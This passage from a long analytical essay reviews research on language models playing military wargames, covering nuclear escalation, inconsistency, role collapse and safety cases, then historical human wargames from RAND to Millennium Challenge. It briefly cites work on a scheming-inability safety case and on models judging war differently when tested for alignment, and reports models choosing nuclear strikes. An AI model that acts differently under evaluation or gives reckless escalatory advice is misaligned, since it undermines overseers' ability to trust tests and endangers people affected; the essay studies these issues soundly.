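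That change is the best evidence for the second explanation, assigned goals. An earlier result also supports it. When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no significant change, but they had taken so few of these actions to begin with that the number could not have fallen much. But assigned goals are not a sufficient explanation either. Touchent told all nine models to win, yet with the prompt in English and Alpha already ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did.

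The case for the third explanation, fixed menus, is weaker. A menu could cause escalation by leaving out what a cautious player would prefer, such as a conditional offer or a request for more information. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in more than half of those on arms control, where they proposed attaching conditions to cooperation. But in 28 of the 40 cases across all topics, at least one of two expert reviewers judged the model's own proposal closest to the answer it had usually given from the menu. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. Menus may make models look somewhat less flexible than they are, but don't seem to create much aggression by themselves. League and Dawson's third version, which had no menu, also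 ended in nuclear war.

A menu of actions can still affect the results through how the actions are scored. Payne's menu included eight concessions, but the rules made every one a losing move.

### Runs that would separate them

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of one model. Half the runs would give the players a goal and half would let them set their own. Within each half, some players would choose from a menu and others would describe their moves freely. If only one of the three explanations were correct, nuclear use would follow one of these patterns:

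| Version of the game | If training texts are the cause | If assigned goals are the cause | If menus are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goals, free moves | Common | Rare | Rare |
| Own goals, menu | Common | Rare | Common |
| Assigned goal, free moves | Common | Common | Rare |
| Assigned goal, menu | Common | Common | Common |

League and Dawson's first and third versions correspond to the first and third rows, and their results match the column for assigned goals. Payne's tournament is closest to the last row, where all three explanations predict the same thing, so it can't distinguish between them. The second row is the most useful to fill in next.

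League and Dawson estimate that the experiment would need only a few hundred runs. With 300, half of them with an assigned goal, it could reliably detect a rise in nuclear use from 30% to 46%. It should also use the same adjudication throughout. A formula can score moves from a menu, but an umpire, human or AI, has to judge what a freely described move achieves, and a lenient one could make free play look safer than it is. It would be safest to have the same umpire rule on both kinds of move without knowing which version produced them.

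More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove any bias specific to the chosen model. League and Dawson therefore want to repeat the work on other models later, preferably ones that researchers can store themselves, so that a developer's update does not change the player halfway through.

This design can show whether a model escalates when it isn't given a goal or a menu of moves, but it cannot show that training texts are the reason, because every run uses a model with the same training. To test that, researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model further on accounts of how crises ended peacefully, and another copy on an equal amount of deterrence theory. Both copies would then play the version in which they choose their own goals and moves. If the copy trained on deterrence theory used nuclear weapons more often, that would directly support Panda and Reddie's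 explanation, and their advice that strategists should write more about how to live with defeat.

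## Comparisons of language models with human players

To find out whether a person in a model's place would also escalate, researchers have to put people and models through the same crisis and compare their choices. They could not infer this just from knowing exactly why the model escalates.

### One Taiwan crisis for experts and models

Max Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). The 107 human players were experts from the armed forces, intelligence agencies, government and universities, and they formed 21 teams. Each team acted as the US National Security Council in a crisis between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait.

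In the first move, teams decided when American ships could open fire and how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied what teams read about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, every team learned that the weapon had gone wrong and killed Chinese militia members. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others a China that wanted to preserve the status quo. Teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves.

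GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game 80 times each. In each game, a single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players and then gave their decision. The imaginary players' backgrounds came from the real players' survey answers.

The difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose an action was not statistically significant for 13 of the 21 actions. For GPT-4, it was not significant for eight. With only 21 human teams, this is weak evidence of agreement. If half the experts chose an action, a model's rate would have to differ by roughly 34 percentage points for the comparison to detect the gap reliably, so the experiment may have missed some real differences. The differences it did find are better established. If the models had behaved exactly like the experts, chance would have produced about one significant difference in 21, but GPT-3.5 had eight and GPT-4 had 13.

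As with experts and students, the more important question is whether both groups react in the same way to the fact being varied.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on expert teams | Effect on both models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI weapon | Not significant, though there was a tendency | Significant |
| Training of the crew | Not significant | Not significant |
| China's attitude after the deaths | Significant | Significant |

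The mismatch in the first row may be due to sample size. If about half the expert teams read that the weapon was accurate, the experiment could reliably detect an effect on experts only if it was at least about 60 percentage points, compared with about 31 points for the models. The table is consistent with models reacting just as experts do, but also with quite large differences between them.

### How the set-up changed the models' aggression

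Lamparth and colleagues measured aggression by counting a team's aggressive actions and subtracting its de-escalatory ones. When they asked a model directly for a team's decision, it was less aggressive than the human experts. When they had it write out the team's discussion first, its aggression rose towards the human level. But it also chose more actions in total, which moved its choices further from the experts'. Judged by the aggression score alone, the discussion would have seemed to make the model behave more like the experts.

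In the version used for the final comparison, the two models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels in 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4, and called up reserves or began a draft in 52 more.

The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding them to GPT-3.5's briefing made it fire on Chinese vessels in 17 more games per hundred, even though the last priority was to avoid escalation. The model may have been following the order of the list, since shooting first can look like a way to protect a crew. Expert players had the same list, but they could also ask each other what the president would want.

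### Pacifists who play like sociopaths

The players simulated by the language model rarely argued. They made short statements and agreed with the previous speaker, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players had to reach agreement through discussion did not help.

Changing the simulated players' professions, ages and genders made no significant difference to their decisions either. Nor did describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. This is a serious failing in a substitute for human players. In the cabinet game that Schneider and colleagues ran, one team removed a head of state who wanted to use nuclear weapons. Researchers cannot use a model that plays pacifists and sociopaths so similarly to predict when a team would do that, or to help settle whether experts play differently from other people.

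GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now obsolete. GPT-4 wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and Lamparth and colleagues expected later models to improve further. They left open whether it would help to have a separate model play each team member. Even if the simulated discussions became more convincing, researchers would still need to check that changing the makeup of a simulated team changes its decisions about as much as it does for human teams.

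Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decision-making would not capture how weird people are. If so, a model that matches the average expert could still fail to reproduce the eccentric player whose idea changes the game.

### Twenty answers to the same question

A menu of 21 actions makes answers easy to compare, but officials would probably ask a model for advice in ordinary language. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used a slightly modified version of the Taiwan game without the menu. They asked each of five models for a recommendation 20 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

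The researchers compared answers using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Counting shared words would not work, because "people like foreign cars" and "consumers prefer imported cars" mean nearly the same thing but share only one word. BERTScore turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matches it with the most similar one in the other answer, and combines the similarities into a score. The inconsistency between two answers is one minus that score, so identical answers get 0 and unrelated ones about 1. A model's inconsistency is the average across all 190 pairs of its twenty answers.

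To interpret their inconsistency scores, Shrivastava and colleagues rewrote answers to general-knowledge questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, and rearranging the sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They therefore treated 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

Inconsistency scores indicated that each of the five models gave answers that differed in meaning. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Removing the countries' names did not eliminate the inconsistency. The answers became more alike later in the crisis, after an American ship had caused Chinese casualties, perhaps because fewer sensible recommendations remained.

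Some of this variation is deliberate, because developers build randomness into how a model picks its words. Users can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model gives much the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. But when Shrivastava and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the answers from most of the models could vary more than they had with the randomness on. An official who asks the same question ten times at a temperature of zero might mistake the repeated answer for a firm judgement, even though a synonym in the question could have changed it.

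The study has no human baseline. Twenty expert teams would also give different recommendations, and a model that stands in for a population of experts should vary about as much. The score also treats all differences in meaning alike, so two answers that recommend different sanctions could be scored as far apart as one that recommends talks and one that recommends an attack.

Newer models are still inconsistent, although researchers have measured this in other ways. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested in 2026 switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on about a quarter of escalation questions. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested models on cybersecurity decisions, using maps of the routes an intruder could take through a network, and compared their choices with the best strategy according to game theory. The models often found strong strategies, but small changes in how the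 researchers presented the problem could lead to significantly different ones. These results don't show whether inconsistency has fallen since 2024, which would require giving current models the original test.

### ChatGPT as Russia

A model may be useful as an opponent even if it cannot replace a whole team of experts. RAND's crisis exercises had nobody to play China, and one reason organisers leave out the adversary is that good red teams are expensive and hard to assemble. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute used ChatGPT 4.0 as a cheap substitute, having it play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*).

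The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort. NATO's players had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. ChatGPT received the same scenario and produced one national decision per turn. Its prompt assigned weights to different Russian institutions, with the highest for Vladimir Putin's regime, and penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked each move for obvious errors but did not rewrite any.

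When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged film footage to make the Norwegians look like aggressors and ordered undersea operations that Russia could deny. These moves divided the attachés. Some wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument.

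The attachés and four outside Russia experts assessed ChatGPT's play afterwards. Both groups found its tendency toward ambiguity and deniability realistic, but thought it neglected Putin's personal role. The outside experts also found it too calm. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, made a disproportionate or emotional move, or contacted another leader privately. One expert called its play logical and measured, which people do not always associate with the Kremlin, and another said it lacked the repeated games of chicken.

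Reviewers praised ChatGPT in some feedback for moving its pressure from one area to another as NATO responded, but other feedback was that it added pressure whatever NATO did. Both could be true if ChatGPT changed its methods but not its overall course. Wolfe reports that individual reviewers sometimes had widely different concerns, but gives no scores and does not say how many people held each view.

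ChatGPT's caution may be weak evidence of how language models behave in general. Its instructions penalised escalation, which Wolfe gives as one likely cause of the caution. In Payne's tournament, where the rules rewarded escalation, models used nuclear weapons in most games. An organiser can apparently get a cautious or an escalatory adversary by changing the instructions.

### Why a plausible Russia may be the wrong one

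The reviewers judged whether ChatGPT's moves looked like something Russia would do. Suppose that at some point in the crisis an expert would find six moves believable, and Russia would make one of them. A model that picks one of the six at random would satisfy the expert every time but would pick Russia's actual move only one time in six, on average. If Russia would instead make a move that no expert expects, the model could satisfy every reviewer without ever picking that move.

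ChatGPT's mistakes show how hard it is to judge even whether a move is plausible. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing a 1974 maritime safety convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, provides for no such zones. Yet Wolfe praises ChatGPT for inventing a legal framework that forced the allies to debate how to answer it, and a real government might well make a false legal claim on purpose. Nobody could tell whether ChatGPT's claim was a bluff or a mistake, partly because the prompt didn't require it to explain why it had rejected other moves.

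Wolfe suggests adding sensitivity to humiliation, a profile of the leader and sudden changes in the appetite for risk. The reviewers would probably find that version more realistic, but their approval could not show that their theory of Russia was correct, because the designers would have built the version from that theory. The model may also have its own biases. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Experts who learned about Russia from some of the same Western writing as the model might not notice this bias.

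A human red team has many of these faults too. The mostly Western players who represented China in Intelligence Rising were also guessing. The Arctic exercise had no human Russia team, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT did better or worse than analysts would have. Organisers could run the same crisis with a human team and a model and have experts rate the moves without knowing who made them, but this would compare only how plausible the moves were. To measure accuracy, researchers need a record of what governments actually did. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* takes a step in this direction by comparing models' moves with the behaviour of states in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Wolfe concedes that validating an AI adversary's accuracy is "inherently difficult".

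### The category error

Panda and Reddie object to using models as players on more basic grounds. They think people who treat a game between models as a wargame make a category error by confusing a method for studying human thinking with a search for the best strategy. A wargame's organisers want to learn how players reach their decisions as well as what they decide, including which intelligence reports a tired player ignores and whether a group is more aggressive than its members would be alone. A game between models produces data about models rather than about people.

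A language model that found the best possible move in every crisis would be a worse guide to what a frightened cabinet would do. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2021 work by Emery on the US military's earlier attempts to replace human players with computer models. Those attempts led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use.

The farcical discussions in the Taiwan game support Panda and Reddie, since they suggest that a model could choose many of the same actions as experts without reproducing anything about how a group of people argues. Panda and Reddie also point out that researchers can't easily find out why a model made a particular move, whereas people can at least discuss their reasons in a debrief. This probably overstates the difference a little, because people also invent reasons after the fact, but in a debrief other players can challenge those reasons.

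They do see many uses for models elsewhere in a game. A model could draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players might ask, check a plot for contradictions, or find patterns in hundreds of pages of notes. It could also help a human red team think through an adversary's options. In all of these uses, people still make the decisions the researchers are studying.

### If leaders ask models for advice

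The simplest reply is that a government may need data about the models themselves, because a model's tendencies could affect decisions in a crisis if a president's staff consult it. Shrivastava and colleagues list military uses that had already begun by 2024, including battle planning in the US Army and Marine Corps. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) justifies Payne's research on the grounds that armed forces are increasingly experimenting with AI-assisted analysis.

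Panda and Reddie can accept this, since they object only to drawing conclusions about people. But the reply requires a different kind of game, with human players and an AI adviser, like the experiments Rautenbach proposes. A game between two models does not show whether an official would follow a model's advice to strike, ignore it, or become more cautious because the model seems reckless.

### Cheap hypotheses

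Another reply is that games played by language models can help researchers choose what to test on people. Conventional wargames are expensive, so organisers run few of them, and CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* criticises these games for tending towards worst-case scenarios. If a game opens with China already mobilised for war and American forces out of position, the players never see how the crisis might have stopped earlier. Models could help organisers try hundreds of other openings.

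Testing scenario changes on a language model before running human experiments is more useful the more closely the model's reactions follow human ones. Suppose researchers have 100 possible changes to a scenario, of which ten would affect human decisions. They test all 100 on a model, which reacts to seven of those ten and to 18 of the other 90. If they then run human experiments on the 25 changes that affected the model, 28% will find a real effect, compared with 10% if they had chosen changes at random. That would save a lot of money. But if the model reacts to one change in five whether or not people would, the success rate stays at 10% and the model runs don't help researchers choose which experiments to run.

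Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The Taiwan game tested only three changes, and the human sample was too small to show clearly whether people and models differed on one of them. A study with 30 or 40 changes and several hundred players would provide much better evidence. It would be expensive, but researchers could use its results to decide which later questions they can safely try on a model first.

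### When tabletop exercises and model runs agree

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay reports encouraging agreement between a language model and human players. Keay had the model work through a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a conflict between the United States, China and Russia in 2035, hundreds of times under varying conditions. Countries tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in a region, rather than when they were about to collapse. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage. Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people and from political and military analysis, and all three methods placed nuclear use at thresholds that are "critical but not existential".

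Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if the methods could have produced different results. Keay gave the model material that included military doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames, and also drew on human tabletop exercises when designing the scenarios. If those sources already suggested that leaders turn to nuclear weapons when they are losing a regional war, the model may have repeated the idea. The conclusion may still be correct, but the model runs support it less than a separate experiment would.

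Keay could check this by removing the wargaming material, running the simulations again and seeing whether the threshold moves. A better test would be to record the model's results first, then hold a new tabletop exercise with players and a facilitator who haven't seen them.

Keay wants to use the simulations to map possible routes through a crisis, not to predict which one a government will take. A model can serve this more modest aim without being much like a person. A route that appears in only one run may still be worth a planner's attention. Nuclear use stayed limited in most runs, but it would be a mistake to read that share as the probability that a real nuclear war would stay limited.

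### Five ways a model-run game can mislead

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin and Riedl (2026) are especially worried about open-ended games, in which a model may write both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. They name five ways such games can fail, and the invented crisis over the island can illustrate most of them.

Decision laundering could happen if Blue's defence minister has already decided to scatter the bombers. The minister's staff run the crisis 20 times with slightly different prompts, find three runs in which doing so ends well, and tell the president that the simulation supports the move. The president then mistakes the minister's preference for the result of impartial analysis. Inconsistent models make this easier, because almost any policy will look good in a few runs.

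Adjudication opacity means that nobody can check the rulings. In the original game, control counted arguments and rolled dice to decide whether Blue's message arrived, and Blue could see why it needed to roll a five. A model acting as umpire might instead explain its ruling with a fluent paragraph about distrustful officials in Red's capital. Blue's players couldn't tell whether that explanation came from the facts of the scenario or from spy fiction in the training data.

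Role collapse occurs when characters who should differ start to think alike. If one model plays Red's president, Red's generals and Blue's foreign minister, all of them may weigh risks in the same measured way. The pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan game are a fairly clear example, and Russia's calm behavior in the Arctic exercise may be a milder one.

An umpire's rulings can escalate a crisis even if the players are careful. Under the dice rule, Blue's message had a five in six chance of arriving. Suppose a model acting as umpire lets such messages through only 60% of the time, because failed messages are common in stories about crises. If Blue sends one message in each of three turns, the chance that all three arrive falls from 58% to 22%. Blue behaves the same way, but Red sees more unexplained military moves. An analyst who looked only at the final scores might attribute the escalation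 to the players instead of the umpire.

A failure of strategic imagination is harder to notice because the missing moves never appear in the game. Models playing an AGI race might accelerate, sabotage each other and negotiate in every run, but never try the plan Karl Mueller described, in which China lets the Americans finish first and then steals their research. Running the game ten thousand times could make the gap even harder to notice, since planners may believe that so many runs have covered every possibility.

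*Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies traditional methods of wargame adjudication to AI judges. Organisers could, for instance, have a human panel and a model rule separately on the same moves, then investigate any disagreements. This would help with the AI judge's failures but not with decision laundering, which concerns how people use the results.

### A safety case for a wargame

Matlin and Riedl argue that wargames that use language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is auditable if outsiders can check the evidence and reasoning.

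Established safety engineering is a good guide to what such a document would contain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers examined an AI developer's safety case by trying to show that the system was unsafe. They found that its main claim was vague, its evidence about hazards was limited, and it was unclear which decision it was meant to support. It also left some objections, which safety engineers call defeaters, unanswered and included too little about the organisation that would run the system.

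Suppose a defence ministry wants to use the island game to decide where to base its bombers. Its safety case would start by stating that decision and ruling out other uses, such as advising a president during a real crisis. The main claim would have to be specific enough to be proven wrong, for example that replacing human umpires with the model changes the share of games that end in an attack by no more than five percentage points.

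The ministry would then list what could go wrong, including the five failure modes, and give evidence on each. It might reword every prompt to see whether the recommended bases change, replace cautious characters with reckless ones to see whether their decisions change, and publish every run so that nobody can select only the convenient ones. Next, it would list and answer objections, such as that the model might favour large bases because most of its training texts describe them. The ministry would also state in the case who can reject the game's results and what happens when the developer updates the model.

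Few human wargames would meet this standard. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes ruled differently on whether an advanced AI was safe, and RAND's reports do not give the number of players who supported each proposal, but both projects still offer advice to governments. It would be inconsistent to excuse human games from requirements such as recording the reasons for each ruling. There is still some reason to be stricter with models, because an organiser can run ten thousand model games in the time it takes to arrange one human exercise, and the number of games can make a result look far more certain than it is.

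Matlin and Riedl think the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test models that might influence decisions. A game can show that a model gives reckless advice, but good behaviour in games does not make a safety case. If a model never recommended an unjustified strike in 1,000 runs of a scenario, its true rate of such recommendations in that scenario would probably be below 0.3%, but its rate in a different crisis could be much higher. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises a further difficulty, because if a model's judgements change when researchers are testing it, even a perfect record may not predict its behaviour in a real crisis.

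## How well wargames have matched real events

Human players may also behave differently in a game than in a real crisis, but researchers can at least compare old games with what happened afterwards. The comparison is difficult because governments kept many of the important games secret, designers seldom wrote down what they expected, and a useful warning can lead to changes that make it look wrong. In James Grierson's 1905 game, the British army took 34 days to cross the Channel. In August 1914 most of the expeditionary force crossed in under two weeks, but planners had nine years after the game to improve the arrangements.

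### Two nuclear games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND built rival games, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021) reconstructs them from RAND's archives.

The mathematicians' 1954 version lasted two weeks. Its players jointly ran 19 countries with simple economies, and could trade, form alliances, pay for sabotage or go to war. Olaf Helmer, one of its designers, wanted expert judgement to shape the rules and starting numbers but not the play. He wanted each player to work like an "analogue computer" that turned inputs into decisions, so that a strategy's results in the game would predict its results in the world. The only political scientist among the players complained that the game allowed no real political action, but Helmer replied that it was full of threats, bribes and intrigue.

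RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and ran their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played governments, and three senior American diplomats joined the last round. Players could try anything unless the referees thought it unreasonable for that country. They submitted moves in secret, but the referees could leak a move to the other side or misreport it. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. At one point the Soviet team modernised its forces while pursuing a peaceful foreign policy, and the NATO teams began to doubt their whole plan for a war in Europe. The French team changed its commitments so often that it exasperated the Americans.

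Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. In one of the mathematicians' rounds, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and the player running an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied them both. Emery attributes the difference between the games to emotion. The mathematicians' game presented deaths as percentages in a table. The surviving records contain no explicit moral argument from either group, but one of the social scientists recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility", and people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make the decisions.

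Another possible explanation for the early use of hydrogen bombs is that the rules rewarded it. According to the same table, a country that had not yet been hit that year could destroy 50% of its target's capital and 30% of its population and armed forces, provided the target had also escaped attack the year before. Otherwise the losses were 30%, 15% and 15%. (The table also lists a heavier level of damage that was the same in all cases.) Striking first was therefore up to twice as effective as striking back, and such an advantage makes a crisis unstable.

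The social scientists' rules, by contrast, favored restraint. Every team except the American one was told to act as its real government probably would, and no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so restraint may have been accurate role-play. Four rounds is also a very small sample, especially since the first two were trials lasting a few days each. If half of all such games led to nuclear use, four in a row would still pass without it about 6% of the time.

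Better evidence comes from games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which adopted the social scientists' design. Emery cites Reid Pauly's research on 26 games that diplomats, officers and nuclear strategists played there between 1958 and 1972. Only two involved nuclear use, which is compatible with a true rate of 1% to 25%. Players mostly gave practical reasons for holding back, such as retaliation and damage to their country's reputation, and rarely called nuclear weapons immoral. In a survey of 77 participants, about 50 reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement.

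Emotion may well restrain players, but nobody measured it in the mathematicians' game, and the two RAND games also differed in their rules, secrecy and players. It is impossible to tell from later events which game was more realistic. No nuclear war followed, but a decade without one is likely even if the risk is 1% a year.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The Pentagon ran ten similar games about Southeast Asia, called the Sigma games, between 1962 and 1967, according to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion with historians. The archive record for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members* (1964) describes a four-day game in April 1964 with three teams of about 15 people, two moves and free adjudication. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist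 insurgents in the South), and the third played China.

Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, report that players throughout the series repeatedly concluded that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up, that Washington could not keep the war limited, and that opinion at home and abroad would become a serious problem. In 1962 the red team said that it meant to win even if that took years, and that the blue team seemed to want only to avoid losing. One reason for doubting air power was that the Viet Cong needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day, which could get through almost any bombing.

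These conclusions proved largely correct. The games also correctly anticipated mass protests and a force of more than 500,000 American troops. According to the Hoover Institution, they accurately predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and of the Marines' landing at Da Nang. In the game, the Marines arrived on 26 February 1965, ten days before the actual landing on 8 March.

The matches between game dates and real dates are much less impressive than they look. In the April 1964 game, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York that July and showed the United Nations pictures of people killed by American bombs. He never made that trip, and the sustained bombing of the North did not begin until more than seven months later. Suppose a game includes 20 dated events, each of a kind that later happened at some time in the same six months. If the designers had picked every date at random from that period,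 there would be a 92% chance that at least one fell within ten days of the real date, and people remember a match like that and forget misses such as the New York trip.

Researchers could score the series properly, because the Hoover Institution holds original documents from six of the games. They would have to separate findings from premises. For the 1966 game, the designers assumed that North Vietnam was ready to scale down the war so that they could study what might follow. The North's Tet Offensive in January 1968 therefore does not count as a failed prediction. Likewise, a correct date that the designers wrote into a scenario does not count as a successful prediction.

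Even the better predictions were not independent of the policy they predicted. The April game tested strategies that Washington was already considering, and Blue's players across the series included people who were planning the war, so a bombing campaign in the game and one in reality could both come from the same plan. Red's players included officials who had commissioned or heard about RAND's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which described a highly motivated enemy. According to Jacquelyn Schneider, who chaired the Hoover Institution panel, this research also influenced how the control team judged the bombing. The finding that the Viet Cong could withstand air attack therefore came partly from research the players already knew about. It was correct, but the government already had it from other sources. Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, found that CIA analysts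 continually doubted that more military pressure alone could win the war.

There is good evidence that the games influenced arguments inside the government, but two players drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same finding. In 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, asked the secretary of state why they were considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent wargame had shown that these would not work. Ball had opposed a large commitment in Vietnam since 1961, so the game probably gave him a new argument more than it changed his mind. The CIA director, John McCone, wrote that the games had lowered his confidence in bombing. But in April 1965 he argued that if American troops were going to fight on the ground, the air force should hit the North much harder.

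Others rejected the finding altogether. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the results too pessimistic, and critics complained that the games gave air power too little weight. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to President Johnson. The LBJ Presidential Library's *JCS -- SIGMA I-‘66, Game Documentation, 9/66* (1966) shows that papers from the 1966 game are among the White House national security files, so Johnson's staff probably received at least those, but by then the war was well under way. A mid-level game described in the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* ran from 26 to 30 July 1965, and Johnson announced on 28 July, while it was still running, that he was raising the American force in Vietnam to 125,000.

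Johnson might have ignored the findings even if he had read them. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover Institution audience that the president expected the war to be awful but thought that abandoning South Vietnam would be worse. The games could show that bombing would probably fail, but not how much sacrifice was justified to avoid defeat.

### Proud Prophet and the hotline

Proud Prophet, a secret American wargame held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Rautenbach writes that it shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The best-known account comes from the political scientist Paul Bracken, who was involved in the game. He says that Caspar Weinberger, then the defence secretary, secretly took part, and that the simulated war killed half a billion people. The government has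 released its own report only with heavy redactions.

The timing leaves room for doubt about the game's effect on policy, although it is quite plausible that a defence secretary would change his mind about limited strikes after taking part in a simulated nuclear war. President Reagan had already said in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Later in 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it had left him depressed. That autumn a NATO exercise also alarmed Soviet intelligence. A memo like Ball's, in which an official cited a game as a reason for changing a plan, would be much stronger evidence than the order of events.

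Players' shock is also a poor measure of what a game has shown. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the MIT games, compared leaving one to waking from a vivid dream, according to Emery. One student, a staunch Democrat who had played the United States, said afterwards, "For the first time in my life I sympathize with John Foster Dulles", the Republican secretary of state. The student may have learned something true about diplomacy or may just have identified with the role. A player who watches a limited strike grow into a general war may remember it for years, but the same player might have concluded that limited strikes work if the control team had ruled that Moscow accepted a ceasefire.

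People often credit a game with another success, the hotline between Washington and Moscow. RAND Europe's brochure *A focus on gaming for research* (2020) states that the idea for "the famous red telephone" arose from a RAND game in 1961, but it gives no source. The first hotline, which the two governments agreed in June 1963 to install, carried typed messages and was not a telephone.

Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had already called for a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders in an open letter in 1960, before the game was played. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the need obvious, because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The 1961 game may still have persuaded some officials who played it, and the economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games that year, did promote a direct link. If so, the game would have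 been one influence among several, a smaller role than claimed in the brochure.

### Millennium Challenge

Sponsors sometimes change a game while it is running. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, which combined live troops with computer simulation to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a country on the Persian Gulf. Because Blue, the US side, expected to intercept Red's communications, Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch aircraft. Red then attacked Blue's fleet with a large salvo of cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

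The organisers brought the ships back and carried on. General Peter Pace argued that stopping on the first day would have wasted the other 13. That was reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting to train, but the restrictions that followed are much harder to defend. Controllers ordered Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and told it not to fire on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report that it had restricted Red until the ending was scripted, which ensured that Blue won.

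The exercise does not prove that small boats and missiles would destroy an American fleet, though many people cite it as proof, because the losses depended on the simulation's assumptions about how many missiles would get through. The opening attack did show that a plan based on intercepting radio messages may fail against a commander who stops using the radio, and anyone can check this reasoning without trusting the simulation. Blue's eventual victory is much weaker evidence, because the controllers had stopped Red from resisting the methods they wanted to test.

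Overruling a wargame result isn't always dishonest. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played through their plan, and an umpire's dice gave American land-based bombers nine hits, enough to sink two carriers. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, cut the number to three, so that only one carrier sank, and later returned that one to play as well. Japan lost both carriers and two others in the real battle, and the story has become a standard warning about commanders who refuse to hear bad news. Ugaki's ruling was still closer to the truth than the dice, because American land-based bombers hit no carriers. Dive bombers from American carriers sank them. Ugaki's mistake was to carry on without examining what would happen if the carriers were caught by surprise.

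An umpire can replay a scenario honestly by keeping the first result, stating what has changed and giving both sides the same freedom as before, so that readers can compare the two outcomes. At Millennium Challenge, the second outcome replaced the first as the basis for judging the new methods.

### What the Pacific games missed

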